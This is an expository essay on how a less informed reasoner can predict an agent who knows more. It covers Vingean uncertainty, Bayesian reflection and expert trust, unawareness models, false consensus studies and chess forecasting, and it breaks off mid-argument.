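# Predicting an agent that knows more than you do when you cannot represent its beliefs

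## The problem of predicting an agent that knows more than you

People usually predict what others will do by working out what they want and believe, then asking what someone with those wants and beliefs would do. This method works less well when the other person understands the situation better than the forecaster does. A patient may know that his surgeon wants him to recover but not which operation she will choose, because her choice depends on anatomy he never learned. Researchers have studied versions of this problem in epistemology, game theory, cognitive science and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed reasoners.

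Abram Demski, who works in agent foundations, described the problem using two characters. Bob, the modeller, has limited memory and computation, and he is trying to predict Alice, the agent. He believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He need not like her goals, but he expects whatever she does to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can come up with. Demski called what Bob sees in Alice "Vingean agency", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and later treated optimization as a type of it in *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023).

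All of this describes Bob's opinion of Alice, which may be wrong. It is about what he expects of her plans beforehand, so bad luck after a good choice does not prove him wrong.

### Credence, expected utility and the scoring of forecasts

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* describes a person's degree of belief in A as a measure of how willing they are to act on A to get what they prefer. Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of rational credence, requires that credences obey the axioms of probability, so a person's credences in A and in not-A must sum to 1. Its rule for learning, conditionalization, is that when a person learns E, their new credence in A should equal their old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) / P(E).

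Expected utility combines credences with goals. Write u(a, s) for how much an agent values the result of doing a when the world is in state s. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

with the sum running over the possible states, and an ideally rational agent picks the action for which it is highest. Say Bob's credence in rain is 0.3, carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit whatever the weather, and getting soaked costs 10. Carrying has an expected utility of −1 and leaving the umbrella at home has −3, so Bob would carry it. Alice has the same costs, but she has read a perfectly reliable forecast. She will carry the umbrella only if the forecast was for rain. Bob's credence that she will turn up with one should therefore be 0.3, even though he would certainly have brought one himself.

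Theorists often compare forecasts using the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, a probability of one half on the true outcome scores −1, and a probability of zero scores minus infinity. If Bob's real credences are q and he announces p, he expects to score Σ q log p, which is greatest when p equals q. Announcing anything else lowers his expected score by Σ q log(q/p), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *more on predicting agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a threshold on this divergence as a test of whether a model of an agent is accurate enough. In the umbrella example, Bob's forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of about −0.9. If he had reasoned from what he would do himself and put 0.99 on Alice carrying one, it would have been about −4.7.

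Good calibration alone is of little use here. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, part of an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, gives the example of a chess position with 20 legal moves. A forecaster who gives each move a 5 per cent chance will be well calibrated, because exactly one in twenty of those moves gets played. But his base-2 logarithmic score is −4.3 whichever move is played, and he has not predicted which moves are more likely. Wrongly ruling out a move is worse. If Bob gives a move zero probability because he can see no point in it, and Alice plays it, his score falls to minus infinity and no later prediction can raise it.

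### Three ways of knowing more

Alice may have seen more than Bob, for example by reading the weather forecast. She may have computed more from what both of them have seen, like a chess program looking at the same board. Or she may have concepts that he lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, gives a good example of this last case in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the surfaces would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because he does not know the facts that make it work. Yudkowsky speaks only of missing facts, but many of those facts are about pressure and heat in terms that nobody then had. Modern physics would be an opaque theory to the householder, meaning a body of belief that he knows someone else holds but cannot reconstruct or reason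 with.

Standard probability theory can handle cases where Alice has more evidence than Bob. Bob lists the observations Alice might have made, works out what she would do after each, and weights each answer by his credence that she made that observation, as in the umbrella calculation. This can be laborious, but it is conceptually straightforward.

The probability axioms don't account for what Alice learns through extra computation. If A entails B, they require P(B) to be at least as large as P(A), so Bob must be certain of everything that follows from what he is already certain of. A person with coherent credences is therefore logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces dissatisfaction with this at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1950. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the ideal reasoner with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold the entire game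 in his mind. Alexei may be uncertain which game he is playing, but he knows what any sequence of button presses would do in a given game. If Bob and Alice were both like Alexei and had the same evidence, neither could know more than the other.

Connect Four shows how much this assumes. The rules take a minute to learn, and they determine that the first player wins with perfect play, as Allen and Allis independently worked out in 1988. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a table of wins, draws and losses for every position, which took 47 hours on a single processor core and fills 89.6 gigabytes. A Bob with coherent credences would have known the whole table as soon as someone explained the rules. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, report wide agreement that the assumption is a problem for any account of limited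 reasoners, but no satisfying way yet to drop it within a Bayesian framework. They complain that some proposals only replace one logical idealization with another.

Economists and logicians study missing concepts under the heading of unawareness. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) gives the now-standard definition, in which an agent is unaware of an event when she does not know it, does not know that she does not know it, and so on. The standard model of knowledge has trouble expressing this. It starts with a set of possible states of the world, and an event is a set of those states. A person knows an event when it holds in every state she considers possible. In the usual version, the states fall into separate cells and she always knows which cell she is in. She can therefore always check whether an event holds throughout her cell, and if it does not, she knows that she does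 not know it, so she is never unaware of any event.

In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that loosening the cells does not help. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) gives the usual reading of their theorem, that no standard model of this type can represent unawareness properly. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) accepts the proof but argues that it is too narrow to support this reading. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, avoids the theorem by slightly weakening one axiom and using states that need not settle every question. So a theorist can model someone who lacks a concept. It is less clear that this helps Bob, because the theorist writes down the events that Bob has never thought of, and Bob cannot do that himself. But Bob is usually better off than the strict definition allows, because he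 knows that Alice has a theory he lacks and may even know its name.

### Vinge's principle

Vinge once wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* states the lesson in Yudkowsky's phrasing, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The real-life version, given in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

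If Bob could predict the move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s, would make in any position, he could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. He does not play that well, so he cannot predict all of its moves. He may still foresee some of them, such as an obvious recapture, and he may be quite sure that Deep Blue will beat him. Being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty.

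One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand, with pencil and paper, and get every move right. That is true, given an absurd amount of time, so the principle has to be about prediction within limits of time and memory, which Bob is assumed to have. A commenter on *more on predicting agents* argued that predicting people does not mean playing as well as they do. If Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, each may foresee exactly what the other will do and still think their own way is better. This is right, but it doesn't contradict the principle, which is only that Bob *could* play as well. In Demski's set-up, Bob would choose what he predicts Alice would choose, since he already believes that her choices are at least as good as his.

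The converse of the principle is false, because an agent can be unpredictable without being clever. A true random number generator is the extreme case. Yudkowsky adds that an AI might keep surprising people while being less competent than they are, because it searches a part of a large space of strategies that they find hard to think about.

The principle also fails where Bob already knows the best play. Nobody can do better than draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the basic strategy. In Connect Four, anyone with Böck's program can see that the first player should open in the centre and can win by the 41st move, counting both players' moves. Bob may still be unable to predict each of Alice's moves, because a position can offer several equally good ones, but he no longer expects her to find a better move than he can.

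Such games are safe to reason about only while they stay closed. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes logical chess, in which the rules are the laws of physics and nothing exists except the board and two players, from real-world chess, in which a player can bribe the opponent or move the pieces when nobody is looking. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich for a given mind when it has too many irregular possibilities for that mind to find all the best strategies, and when its known mechanics set no easy limits on what could happen. On that scale, logical noughts and crosses is at the poor end, the real world is at the rich end, and noughts and crosses played across a real table is richer than logical go.

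### Knowing that Alice believes something, and being able to use it

Suppose Bob learns that Alice believes X, and he trusts her, so he believes X too. Most of the subject depends on whether this helps him predict her. It helps only if P(Alice does a, given X) differs from P(Alice does a) for some action a, and Bob can work out the difference. A patient who overhears that his surgeon suspects a "dissection" can repeat the word and would bet on her being right, yet his expectations about what she will do next may not change. In that case, he doesn't expect his predictions to score any better. Similarly, a mediocre physicist might know that the inventor of general relativity takes time and space to be relative but be unable to calculate anything from it. The distinction between believing X and being able to predict with it is easy to overlook because an ideal Bayesian, who has already worked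 out all the conditional credences, does not need it.

*more on predicting agents* gives a precise toy case of this problem. Alice meets situations, each labelled by a number x, and responds with f(x), where f is a polynomial of degree k. Bob can represent only polynomials of degree j or less. If j is at least k, Bob can determine f from j + 1 observations and makes no mistakes after that. If j is smaller than k, the post concludes that he will be wrong most of the time. Algebra gives a sharper limit. The difference between f and any polynomial Bob can represent is itself a polynomial of degree k, so it is zero, and Bob is right, for at most k values of x.

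Suppose Alice responds to each number x with x³ − x, and Bob can consider only straight lines as hypotheses about her rule. He sees her respond to −1, 0 and 1 with 0 each time, so the line y = 0 fits all his evidence. Then she responds to 2 with 6, and Bob has to rule out every hypothesis he has, because no straight line fits everything he has seen. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for any reasoner smaller than the world around it. Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of hypotheses and rules out those the evidence contradicts, but such a reasoner may not be able to store even one true hypothesis.

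Suppose we tell Bob that Alice's rule is a cubic. He believes it, but he still cannot predict that she will respond with 60 at x = 4. He does learn that any line he draws will match her rule in at most three situations, so he ought to spread his credence widely instead of betting on his line. Being able to use X is therefore a matter of degree, since here X changes how much Bob should trust his best guess but not the guess itself.

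The polynomial example supports only limited conclusions. In *prediction and capacity to represent*, sbenthall (2014) claimed that predicting an agent at all requires being able to represent its internal structure. One commenter answered that he could predict when birds would migrate while knowing nothing about their internal structure. Another pointed out that a model smaller than the agent can match its behaviour exactly if the agent's workings contain redundancy, and sbenthall agreed. The commenters seem to be right. The example also gives Alice no goals, so counting degrees takes no account of Bob's rough knowledge of what she wants.

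### From an opaque Alice to a predictable one

Demski places the possible Alices on a spectrum. The Alice at one end knows everything Bob knows and more, and the Alice at the other end behaves so simply that Bob can predict her completely. The Alices in between know some things Bob does not but lack some information he has.

How much Vingean agency Alice has depends on the observer. Demski gives the example of ants in his house. He understands how they find food, so for him they have very little Vingean agency. But he can easily take a more naive view, in which the ants simply find the food and how they do it does not matter. He usually does, because it takes less thought. Similarly, if Bob learns more or computes faster, Alice has less Vingean agency relative to him, and eventually none. This need not count against the concept, just as the density of helium explains why a balloon rises even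 though someone who could track every molecule would not need to use density.

Bob's need for a separate account of Alice's beliefs depends on how much he knows compared with her. At one extreme, he does not think she is mistaken about anything, so he has little use for a separate account and can use his own beliefs in place of hers. At the other, he knows the mechanism behind her behavior and can predict it without referring to her beliefs or goals. The account is useful between these extremes, when he knows something she does not. For example, if Bob has seen that the shop is shut and Alice has not, he should expect her to walk there anyway.

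The standard theorems of decision theory belong at the bottom of the spectrum. Savage's theorem, for instance, derives an agent's credences and utilities from a complete record of the choices it would make, including choices it will never face. Bob has no such record. He can assume that Alice maximizes expected utility, but he cannot infer her credences from choices he cannot foresee.

Few agents know strictly more than Bob about everything, and greater intelligence alone would not make Alice one of them. However intelligent she was, if she had received no information from outside, she would not know plain facts that Bob learned by looking out of the window. An agent can also have more evidence, computation or concepts than Bob without having more of all three, so the two cannot always be ranked on a single scale. A chess program, for example, does far more computation than Bob but has no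 evidence that he slept badly. Bob's assumption is safer if he limits it to one domain, and believes only that Deep Blue knows everything he knows about the position on the board.

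## Using your own beliefs in place of the agent's

Demski uses a simple case to show why Bob doesn't need to model Alice's beliefs separately if he thinks she is never mistaken. Suppose Bob knows that Alice wants cheese, and he sees her turn left. He can conclude directly that there is probably cheese on the left, without first inferring that she thinks so. Before she moves, his best guess about her beliefs is what he believes himself, so he can use the own-model strategy of predicting her actions from his own beliefs and her goals.

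The own-model strategy is easy to confuse with action projection, a cruder rule in which Bob works out what he would do in Alice's place and predicts that she will do the same. In the umbrella example, the own-model strategy gave a forecast of 0.3 and action projection gave 0.99. Both use Bob's beliefs, but only the own-model strategy accounts for the fact that Alice may know something he is unsure about.

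### Why Bob expects Alice's credence to equal his own

Demski's claim is about expectations, and it follows from a condition on how Bob would respond if he found out Alice's credence. Let q be a proposition, and let A stand for whatever Alice's credence in q happens to be. Bob does not know A, but he has credences about it. Suppose that for every value r that he thinks A might have,

P(q | A = r) = r.

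So if Bob learned that Alice was 80 per cent sure of q, and learned nothing else, he would become 80 per cent sure of it too. The law of total probability lets him split his present credence in q according to the possible values of A:

P(q) = Σ P(A = r) × P(q | A = r).

By the condition, the last factor is just r, so

P(q) = Σ P(A = r) × r.

The right-hand side is Bob's expectation of Alice's credence in q, which is the average of the credences she might have, weighted by his probability that she has each one. This expectation equals his own credence in q.

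Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. Bob's credence is 0.6 that it is behind door 1 and 0.4 that it is behind door 2. Alice started with the same credences, but she has since received a tip that names the right door 70 per cent of the time, wherever the prize is. Bob does not know what the tip was. The probability that it named door 1 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and in that case Alice's credence in door 1 has risen to 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. If it named door 2, her credence in door 1 has fallen to 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. Bob's expectation of her credence is therefore 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6, the same as his own. But he is certain that her credence is *not* 0.6, since it must be either about 0.78 or about 0.39.

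### Reflection, experts and total trust

Philosophers call the condition reflection. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 as a rule about a person's own future credences. If you learned that you would be 80 per cent sure of something tomorrow, you should be 80 per cent sure of it now. In 1988 Haim Gaifman proposed a rule of the same form for other sources of probability. A source is an expert function for Bob if he would adopt its probabilities on learning them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats both rules as versions of a single principle and argues that it is too strict.

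Dorst and colleagues' objection concerns experts who doubt that they are the expert. Suppose Bob has decided to follow whichever of two surgeons knows more about his condition. Alice knows more, but she is only 80 per cent sure of that. If Bob supposes that Alice is better informed, reflection requires him to adopt all her credences, including her 0.8 credence that she is better informed. But the probability axioms require him to be certain of whatever he supposes. Dorst and colleagues call an expert like Alice modest, and they show that nobody can satisfy reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. But patients clearly can trust surgeons who doubt that they are the better informed.

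A popular repair is to have Bob adopt the credences that the expert *would* have if she learned that she was the expert. This avoids the contradiction but allows Bob to follow experts that nobody should follow. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possibilities, a and b, which Bob thinks equally likely. The expert's credence in a is only 0.2 if a is true, and her credence in b is only 0.2 if b is true. Bob therefore knows that she always favors the false possibility. The repaired rule permits him to treat her as an expert anyway, because learning her credences would reveal which possibility is true.

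This example also bears on Demski's argument, because Bob's expectation of this expert's credence in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as his own credence. The two can therefore be equal even when Bob is certain she will bet on the wrong possibility. This equality follows from reflection but does not imply it, and it gives Bob no reason to think well of Alice's judgment.

Dorst and colleagues propose a different standard, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. Bob should be willing to use the expert's credences instead of his own for any decision he might face. He keeps his own goals throughout, so the test concerns only her beliefs. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

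E_Bob(X | E_Alice(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If Bob learned that Alice's estimate of some quantity was at least t, his own estimate would also be at least t, though it need not match hers exactly. Likewise, if he learned that her estimate was at most t, his would be at most t.

One half of the proof is easy to follow with a money example. Suppose total trust fails because Bob, on learning that Alice valued a gamble at £10 or more, would value it at only £9. Now suppose the choice is between the gamble and a sure sum just below £10, with none of Alice's possible valuations in between. She would take the gamble exactly when she values it at £10 or more, and in those cases Bob thinks it is worth only £9. He would therefore do better to take the sure sum himself than to let her decide.

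The condition has to cover all quantities, not only credences in propositions. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that a version using thresholds on credences, including conditional ones, would be enough, but he and his co-authors later found a counterexample. It has three possibilities, to which Bob gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which is true. Bob satisfies the credence version of the condition, but he values the gamble at −0.26, while each set of credences that he thinks the expert might have values it at 0.3 or more. If Alice is the expert and has the same payoffs, Bob can be certain that she would accept a gamble that he would refuse, so action projection gives the wrong answer.

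Total trust can also be described in purely epistemic terms. Dorst and colleagues show that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences. Bob's attitude to Alice is close to this when he believes that she knows everything he knows and possibly more.

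But total trust does not guarantee the equality that Demski relied on. Suppose again that Bob thinks a and b equally likely. If a is true, the expert gives a 0.9, and if b is true, she gives b 0.8 and a 0.2. Bob should be happy to let her decide, because she is closer to the truth than he is in either case. However, he expects her credence in a to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while his own is 0.5.

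Bob also doesn't have to trust Alice about everything. Dorst and colleagues point out that a person can follow a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. On their account, Bob trusts Alice about a question if he would let her make any decision for him whose outcome depends only on the answer. They also find that when trust is limited to certain questions, total trust is no longer equivalent to reflection, even for an expert with no doubts about herself.

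### The same expected beliefs can lead to different actions

Suppose Alice can either open one of the two doors and keep the prize, worth 1, if she finds it, or take a safe payment of 0.7. Bob knows she wants the largest payoff possible. Under his credences, door 1 has an expected utility of 0.6, door 2 has 0.4 and the safe payment has 0.7, so in her place he would take the safe payment.

Now suppose that Alice has seen where the prize is. She will never take the safe option, because she can get 1 by opening the right door. Bob should predict that she will open door 1 with probability 0.6 and door 2 with probability 0.4. Action projection puts all its weight on the safe option, which is the one thing she will certainly not do, and its logarithmic score is minus infinity wherever the prize is. The own-model forecast has an expected score of −0.97 in base 2. In natural logarithms, whose unit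 is the nat, Bob expects to lose 0.673 nats relative to a perfect forecast:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673.

If he could name only one action, he should name door 1, even though he would not open it himself.

This is consistent with the result about expectations. Alice's credence in door 1 will be either 1 or 0, and Bob's expectation of it is 0.6, the same as his own credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 would take the safe option, but Alice will act on her actual credence, not on Bob's expectation of it. Because the best action changes abruptly when a credence crosses a threshold, Bob has to work out her action for each possible credence before taking the weighted average.

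He therefore needs to know roughly how much she knows. If Alice has only the tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, a tip naming door 1 raises her credence in it to 0.78, and she opens it. A tip naming door 2 raises her credence in it to only 0.61, which is below 0.7, so she takes the safe option. Bob should predict door 1 with probability 0.54 and the safe option with probability 0.46. If her tip is right 80 per cent of the time, she is at least 0.72 confident in whichever door it names, so she never takes the safe option. She opens door 1 with probability 0.56 and door 2 with probability 0.44.

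| What Alice has learned | Her credence in door 1 | Opens door 1 | Opens door 2 | Takes safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than Bob | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A tip that is right 70% of the time | 0.78 or 0.39 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 |
| A tip that is right 80% of the time | 0.86 or 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Where the prize is | 1 or 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Bob's expectation of her credence in door 1 is 0.6 in every row, but the forecasts differ a great deal and change suddenly. If the tip is right less than about 61 per cent of the time, Alice ignores it and takes the safe option, and action projection predicts her choice exactly. Between about 61 and 78 per cent, she follows the tip only if it names door 1. Above 78 per cent, she follows it whichever door it names. At that threshold, a tiny improvement in the tip's reliability moves a probability of 0.44 from the safe option to door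 2.

It is therefore not enough for Bob to know that Alice knows more than he does. If he assumes that she has seen where the prize is, but she only has the 70 per cent tip, there is a 46 per cent chance that she will do something he ruled out. If he is unsure which kind of information she has, he should average the forecasts for each kind, weighted by his credences. Suppose he gives equal credence to the 70 per cent tip, the 80 per cent tip and full knowledge. His forecast is then about 0.57 for door 1, 0.28 for door 2 and 0.15 for the safe option. His expected loss is between 0.85 and 1.17 nats, depending on which case is real. This is worse than if he had known which kind of information she had, but it is always finite. If he cannot assign credences to these cases, he can look for limits on the forecast that hold whatever she knows.

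The own-model strategy is easier to use in the door example than it usually is, because Bob can list everything Alice might have learned about the prize and work out what she would do in response. The patient whose surgeon suspects a dissection can't list what the surgeon might have learned or work out how the surgeon would respond. He can still use the strategy, but his own beliefs might give him only a rough idea of how often surgeons operate on people with his symptoms.

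The strategy can also fail when Alice has all the relevant information but is too cautious about it. Suppose Bob now thinks each door equally likely, and Alice's credences follow Dorst and colleagues' last example. If the prize is behind door 1, her credence that it is there is 0.9, and if it is behind door 2, her credence that it is there is 0.8. Suppose also that the safe option pays 0.85. Alice then opens door 1 if the prize is there, but takes the safe payment if the prize is behind door 2. Bob would let her choose for him, because her choices are worth 0.925 on average and his own best choice is worth 0.85. But if he predicts her by asking what he would do if he knew her credences, he gives a probability of 0.5 to her opening door 2, which she never does. Total trust in Alice is enough for Bob to let her decide, but he also needs to know how confident she is to predict her decision.

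### Whether people project too much

Psychologists usually call it projection when people use their own attitudes and choices to predict other people's. *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reported four studies in which people thought their own responses were more common than people who responded differently thought they were. In the best known, the experimenters asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. Ross and his colleagues took this to be a bias, and later researchers often assumed that people would predict better if they projected less.

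Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested that assumption. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average peer at graduate school or their own spouse. Hoch then used a model to estimate how much weight each participant should have given their own attitudes relative to their other knowledge of the target. Of all participants, 65 per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Among those predicting consumers, 63 per cent gave their own attitudes too much weight, but only 16 per cent of those predicting peers and 24 per cent of those predicting spouses did. Even participants who overestimated how much others agreed with them could often have predicted better by relying more on their own attitudes, because they had trouble finding other useful information and using it consistently.

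Robyn Dawes gave a statistical defence of projection in 1989, when he re-examined the sandwich-board data. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out his reasoning. Suppose a student has no idea what share of students would wear the board, and considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Her own choice is then a random sample of one from the population. If k people out of a sample of n have agreed, the probability that the next person will agree is

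(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The estimate is 2/3 after one agreement and 1/3 after one refusal, so a student who agreed and a student who refused should differ by 33 percentage points if both reason perfectly from their own choices. Dawes (1999) later explained this in terms of correlation. If common behaviours are more likely to turn up in any one person, then seeing a behaviour in one person is evidence that it is common, even when that person is you.

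The argument holds only if the student has no special reason to think she differs from the people she is predicting. Bob has such a reason in the door example, because Alice knows where the prize is and he does not. He would take the safe option because he lacks that knowledge, so his choice is good evidence about other people in his position but not about someone who has seen the prize. Hoch's results fit this condition reasonably well, since relying on themselves helped his participants more when they predicted peers and spouses than when they predicted the average consumer. His study was about attitudes, though, and sharing an attitude is different from sharing a belief about where a prize is. The own-model strategy also does not require Bob to share Alice's attitudes, because he uses her goals instead of his own.

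Krueger and Clement found that people need projection but use it badly. They asked 122 undergraduates whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, and later asked them to estimate what percentage of people would agree with each. The correlation between the estimates and the true percentages averaged only 0.07. It fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, so what little accuracy the students had came from projection. But the students did not know how typical they were. Those whose answers resembled the population's projected no more than those whose answers did not, and on average the students overestimated agreement with the statements they had endorsed. Neither explaining the bias to them nor showing them the correct percentage after each estimate reduced it.

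In another experiment, students learned how one randomly chosen person had responded to a statement. That person's response should carry the same statistical weight as the student's own, but the student's own response made a difference of 21 percentage points to their estimate and the stranger's less than 10.

The third experiment returned to the sandwich board. Students estimated how many people had agreed to wear it, first with no information and then after reading that one, three and finally 20 randomly chosen people had all agreed. At first, students who said they would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who said they would have refused, well within the 33 points that Dawes's formula allows. After 20 agreements, a student's own response should matter very little. Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at about 4.5 points, but the actual gap was still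 about 15. Bob can therefore reasonably project from his own case when he knows almost nothing else about the people he is predicting, but he is likely to keep relying on it after he has better evidence.

### When Bob's own beliefs are the wrong ones to use

The own-model strategy depends on Bob's opinion of Alice being roughly right. It fails most simply when Bob knows something that Alice does not, as when only he has seen that the shop is shut. A commenter replying to Demski pointed out that this can happen even with a very intelligent agent. The commenter added that Bob should consider it possible, but not be confident, that she worked out the missing fact from a pattern he has not noticed.

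Suppose Bob's credence in door 1 is 0.6, the safe option pays 0.7 and Alice has the 70 per cent tip. Bob secretly looks behind the doors and sees the prize behind door 1. There is a 30 per cent chance that Alice's tip named door 2, in which case she will take the safe option, so Bob should forecast 0.7 for door 1 and 0.3 for the safe option. If he predicted her choice from his new beliefs alone, he would be certain that she would open door 1. He now expects her credence in door 1 to be about 0.66, while his own is 1, so the equality from the start of the section no longer holds. Reflection fails too, because Bob would remain certain of door 1 whatever he learned about her credence.

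To get the right forecast, Bob has to keep Alice's beliefs about the prize separate from his own. To do this, he only has to remember what he believed before he looked and how reliable her tip is. He can also include the commenter's qualification that she may have guessed the truth from his expression. If he gives this a 10 per cent chance, his forecast for door 1 rises from 0.7 to 0.73.

Alice may also have plenty of evidence but misjudge it. Suppose Bob has not looked, and Alice has the 70 per cent tip but thinks it is right 80 per cent of the time. She will follow it whichever door it names, opening door 1 with probability 0.54 and door 2 with probability 0.46. If Bob assumes that she weighs the tip correctly, he will predict the safe option when she opens door 2. Her average credence in door 1 is about 0.59, almost the same as Bob's 0.6, so a check on average beliefs would barely reveal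 the problem. The gap is larger in individual cases, such as when the tip names door 2 and she is 73 per cent sure of that door, while Bob would be only 61 per cent sure on the same tip. Her mistake lowers the average value of her choices from about 0.74 to 0.70, which is no more than the safe option is worth.

Finally, Bob may overestimate what Alice knows. If he believes that she has seen the prize when she has only heard the 70 per cent tip, he will give the safe option zero probability, yet she will take it 46 per cent of the time. He cannot detect this mistake by checking his beliefs about the doors, because it is about her. He can protect himself by keeping some doubt about how much she knows. Suppose he gives 95 per cent credence to her having seen the prize and 5 per cent to her having only the tip. If she has seen the prize, his expected loss rises by only 0.02 nats. If she has only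 the tip, his expected loss is about 2.0 nats instead of infinite, and he still has a hypothesis that explains her taking the safe option.

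## Predicting the result instead of the actions

Bob may be able to predict what Alice will achieve even when he cannot list what she might have learned. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. People usually predict how a process will end by starting from its present state and working forward, as astronomers do with the planets. The passenger can predict the arrival without working out the steps in between or knowing where in the city the drive begins.

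Chess is a good test case because both players see the whole board, the rules fix the legal moves, and each side plays to win. Bob knows everything except Deep Blue's reasoning, and that gap is enough to cause Vingean uncertainty, in which he is unsure of the moves but confident of the result.

### Forecasting a game of chess

The Elo system rates chess players by their past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

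E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If Deep Blue's rating is 400 points above Bob's, its expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Bob can work this out before the game starts, without knowing anything about openings.

Real games fit the formula well. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, collected 4.78 million games and found that a player with a 100-point advantage won about 70 per cent of the games that had a winner. The formula gives an expected score of 0.64, which agrees with that figure if about 30 per cent of such games end in draws. In one game, a player rated 2018 beat Viswanathan Anand, who was rated 2794. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.01, so a few upsets like this are unsurprising among millions of games.

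The moves are much harder to forecast. Games in this collection lasted 40 moves a side on average. Suppose Bob guesses each of Deep Blue's moves correctly 40 per cent of the time, and always learns the true move before guessing the next. He will get about 16 of the 40 right, but his chance of getting them all right is 0.4^40, or about 1 in 10^16. In practice his success rate would vary from move to move, which makes the whole sequence even harder to guess. If he has a 70 per cent chance on 20 of the moves and a 10 per cent chance on the other 20, his average is still 40 per cent, but his chance of getting them all right falls to about 1 in 10^23. The lecture slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* make the related point that matching a computer's choice means much less when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal.

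Engine games can vary widely, even over a few moves. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), 100,000 runs of the chess engine Stockfish produced almost 100,000 different move sequences between moves 15 and 20. Their entropy was 16.584 bits, equivalent to 98,262 equally likely sequences. However, Stockfish adds randomness to its choices at lower strength settings, so some of this variety may be unrelated to skill.

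Bob has an advantage in predicting results partly because "Deep Blue wins" covers a huge number of final positions. It also excludes a huge number, so it is a real prediction. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is about how games between them will end.

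Confidence in predicting the winner comes from the skill gap between the two players, not the gap between Deep Blue and the forecaster. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, the date given in *Chess and Informatics* (Arbital wrongly gives 1996). Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to an advantage of only about 58 points, and six games are too few to establish even that. An amateur watching the match could not have predicted the moves and had little reason to be confident about the winner.

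### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital separates forecasts of moves from forecasts of results. Each time it is Deep Blue's turn, Bob writes down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then chooses a move at random with exactly those probabilities. Yudkowsky described an earlier version, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008).

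In any given position, Bob assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, for example 40 per cent to a recapture and 0.1 per cent to giving away the queen. Yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

Bob is right to expect this, because RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond his own and uses it less well than he does. Bob always plays the move he thinks best, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as Bob thinks Deep Blue would. Suppose that on each turn Bob assigns a 5 per cent probability to Deep Blue playing a move that looks to him like a blunder. RandomBlue will then play at least one such move in 87 per cent of 40-move games. Deep Blue will play such moves too, but most of the ones it plays will not actually be blunders.

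An ideal reasoner could not make both forecasts. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the position in which the player makes it. The probability that Deep Blue wins is the sum of these products over all the games it wins:

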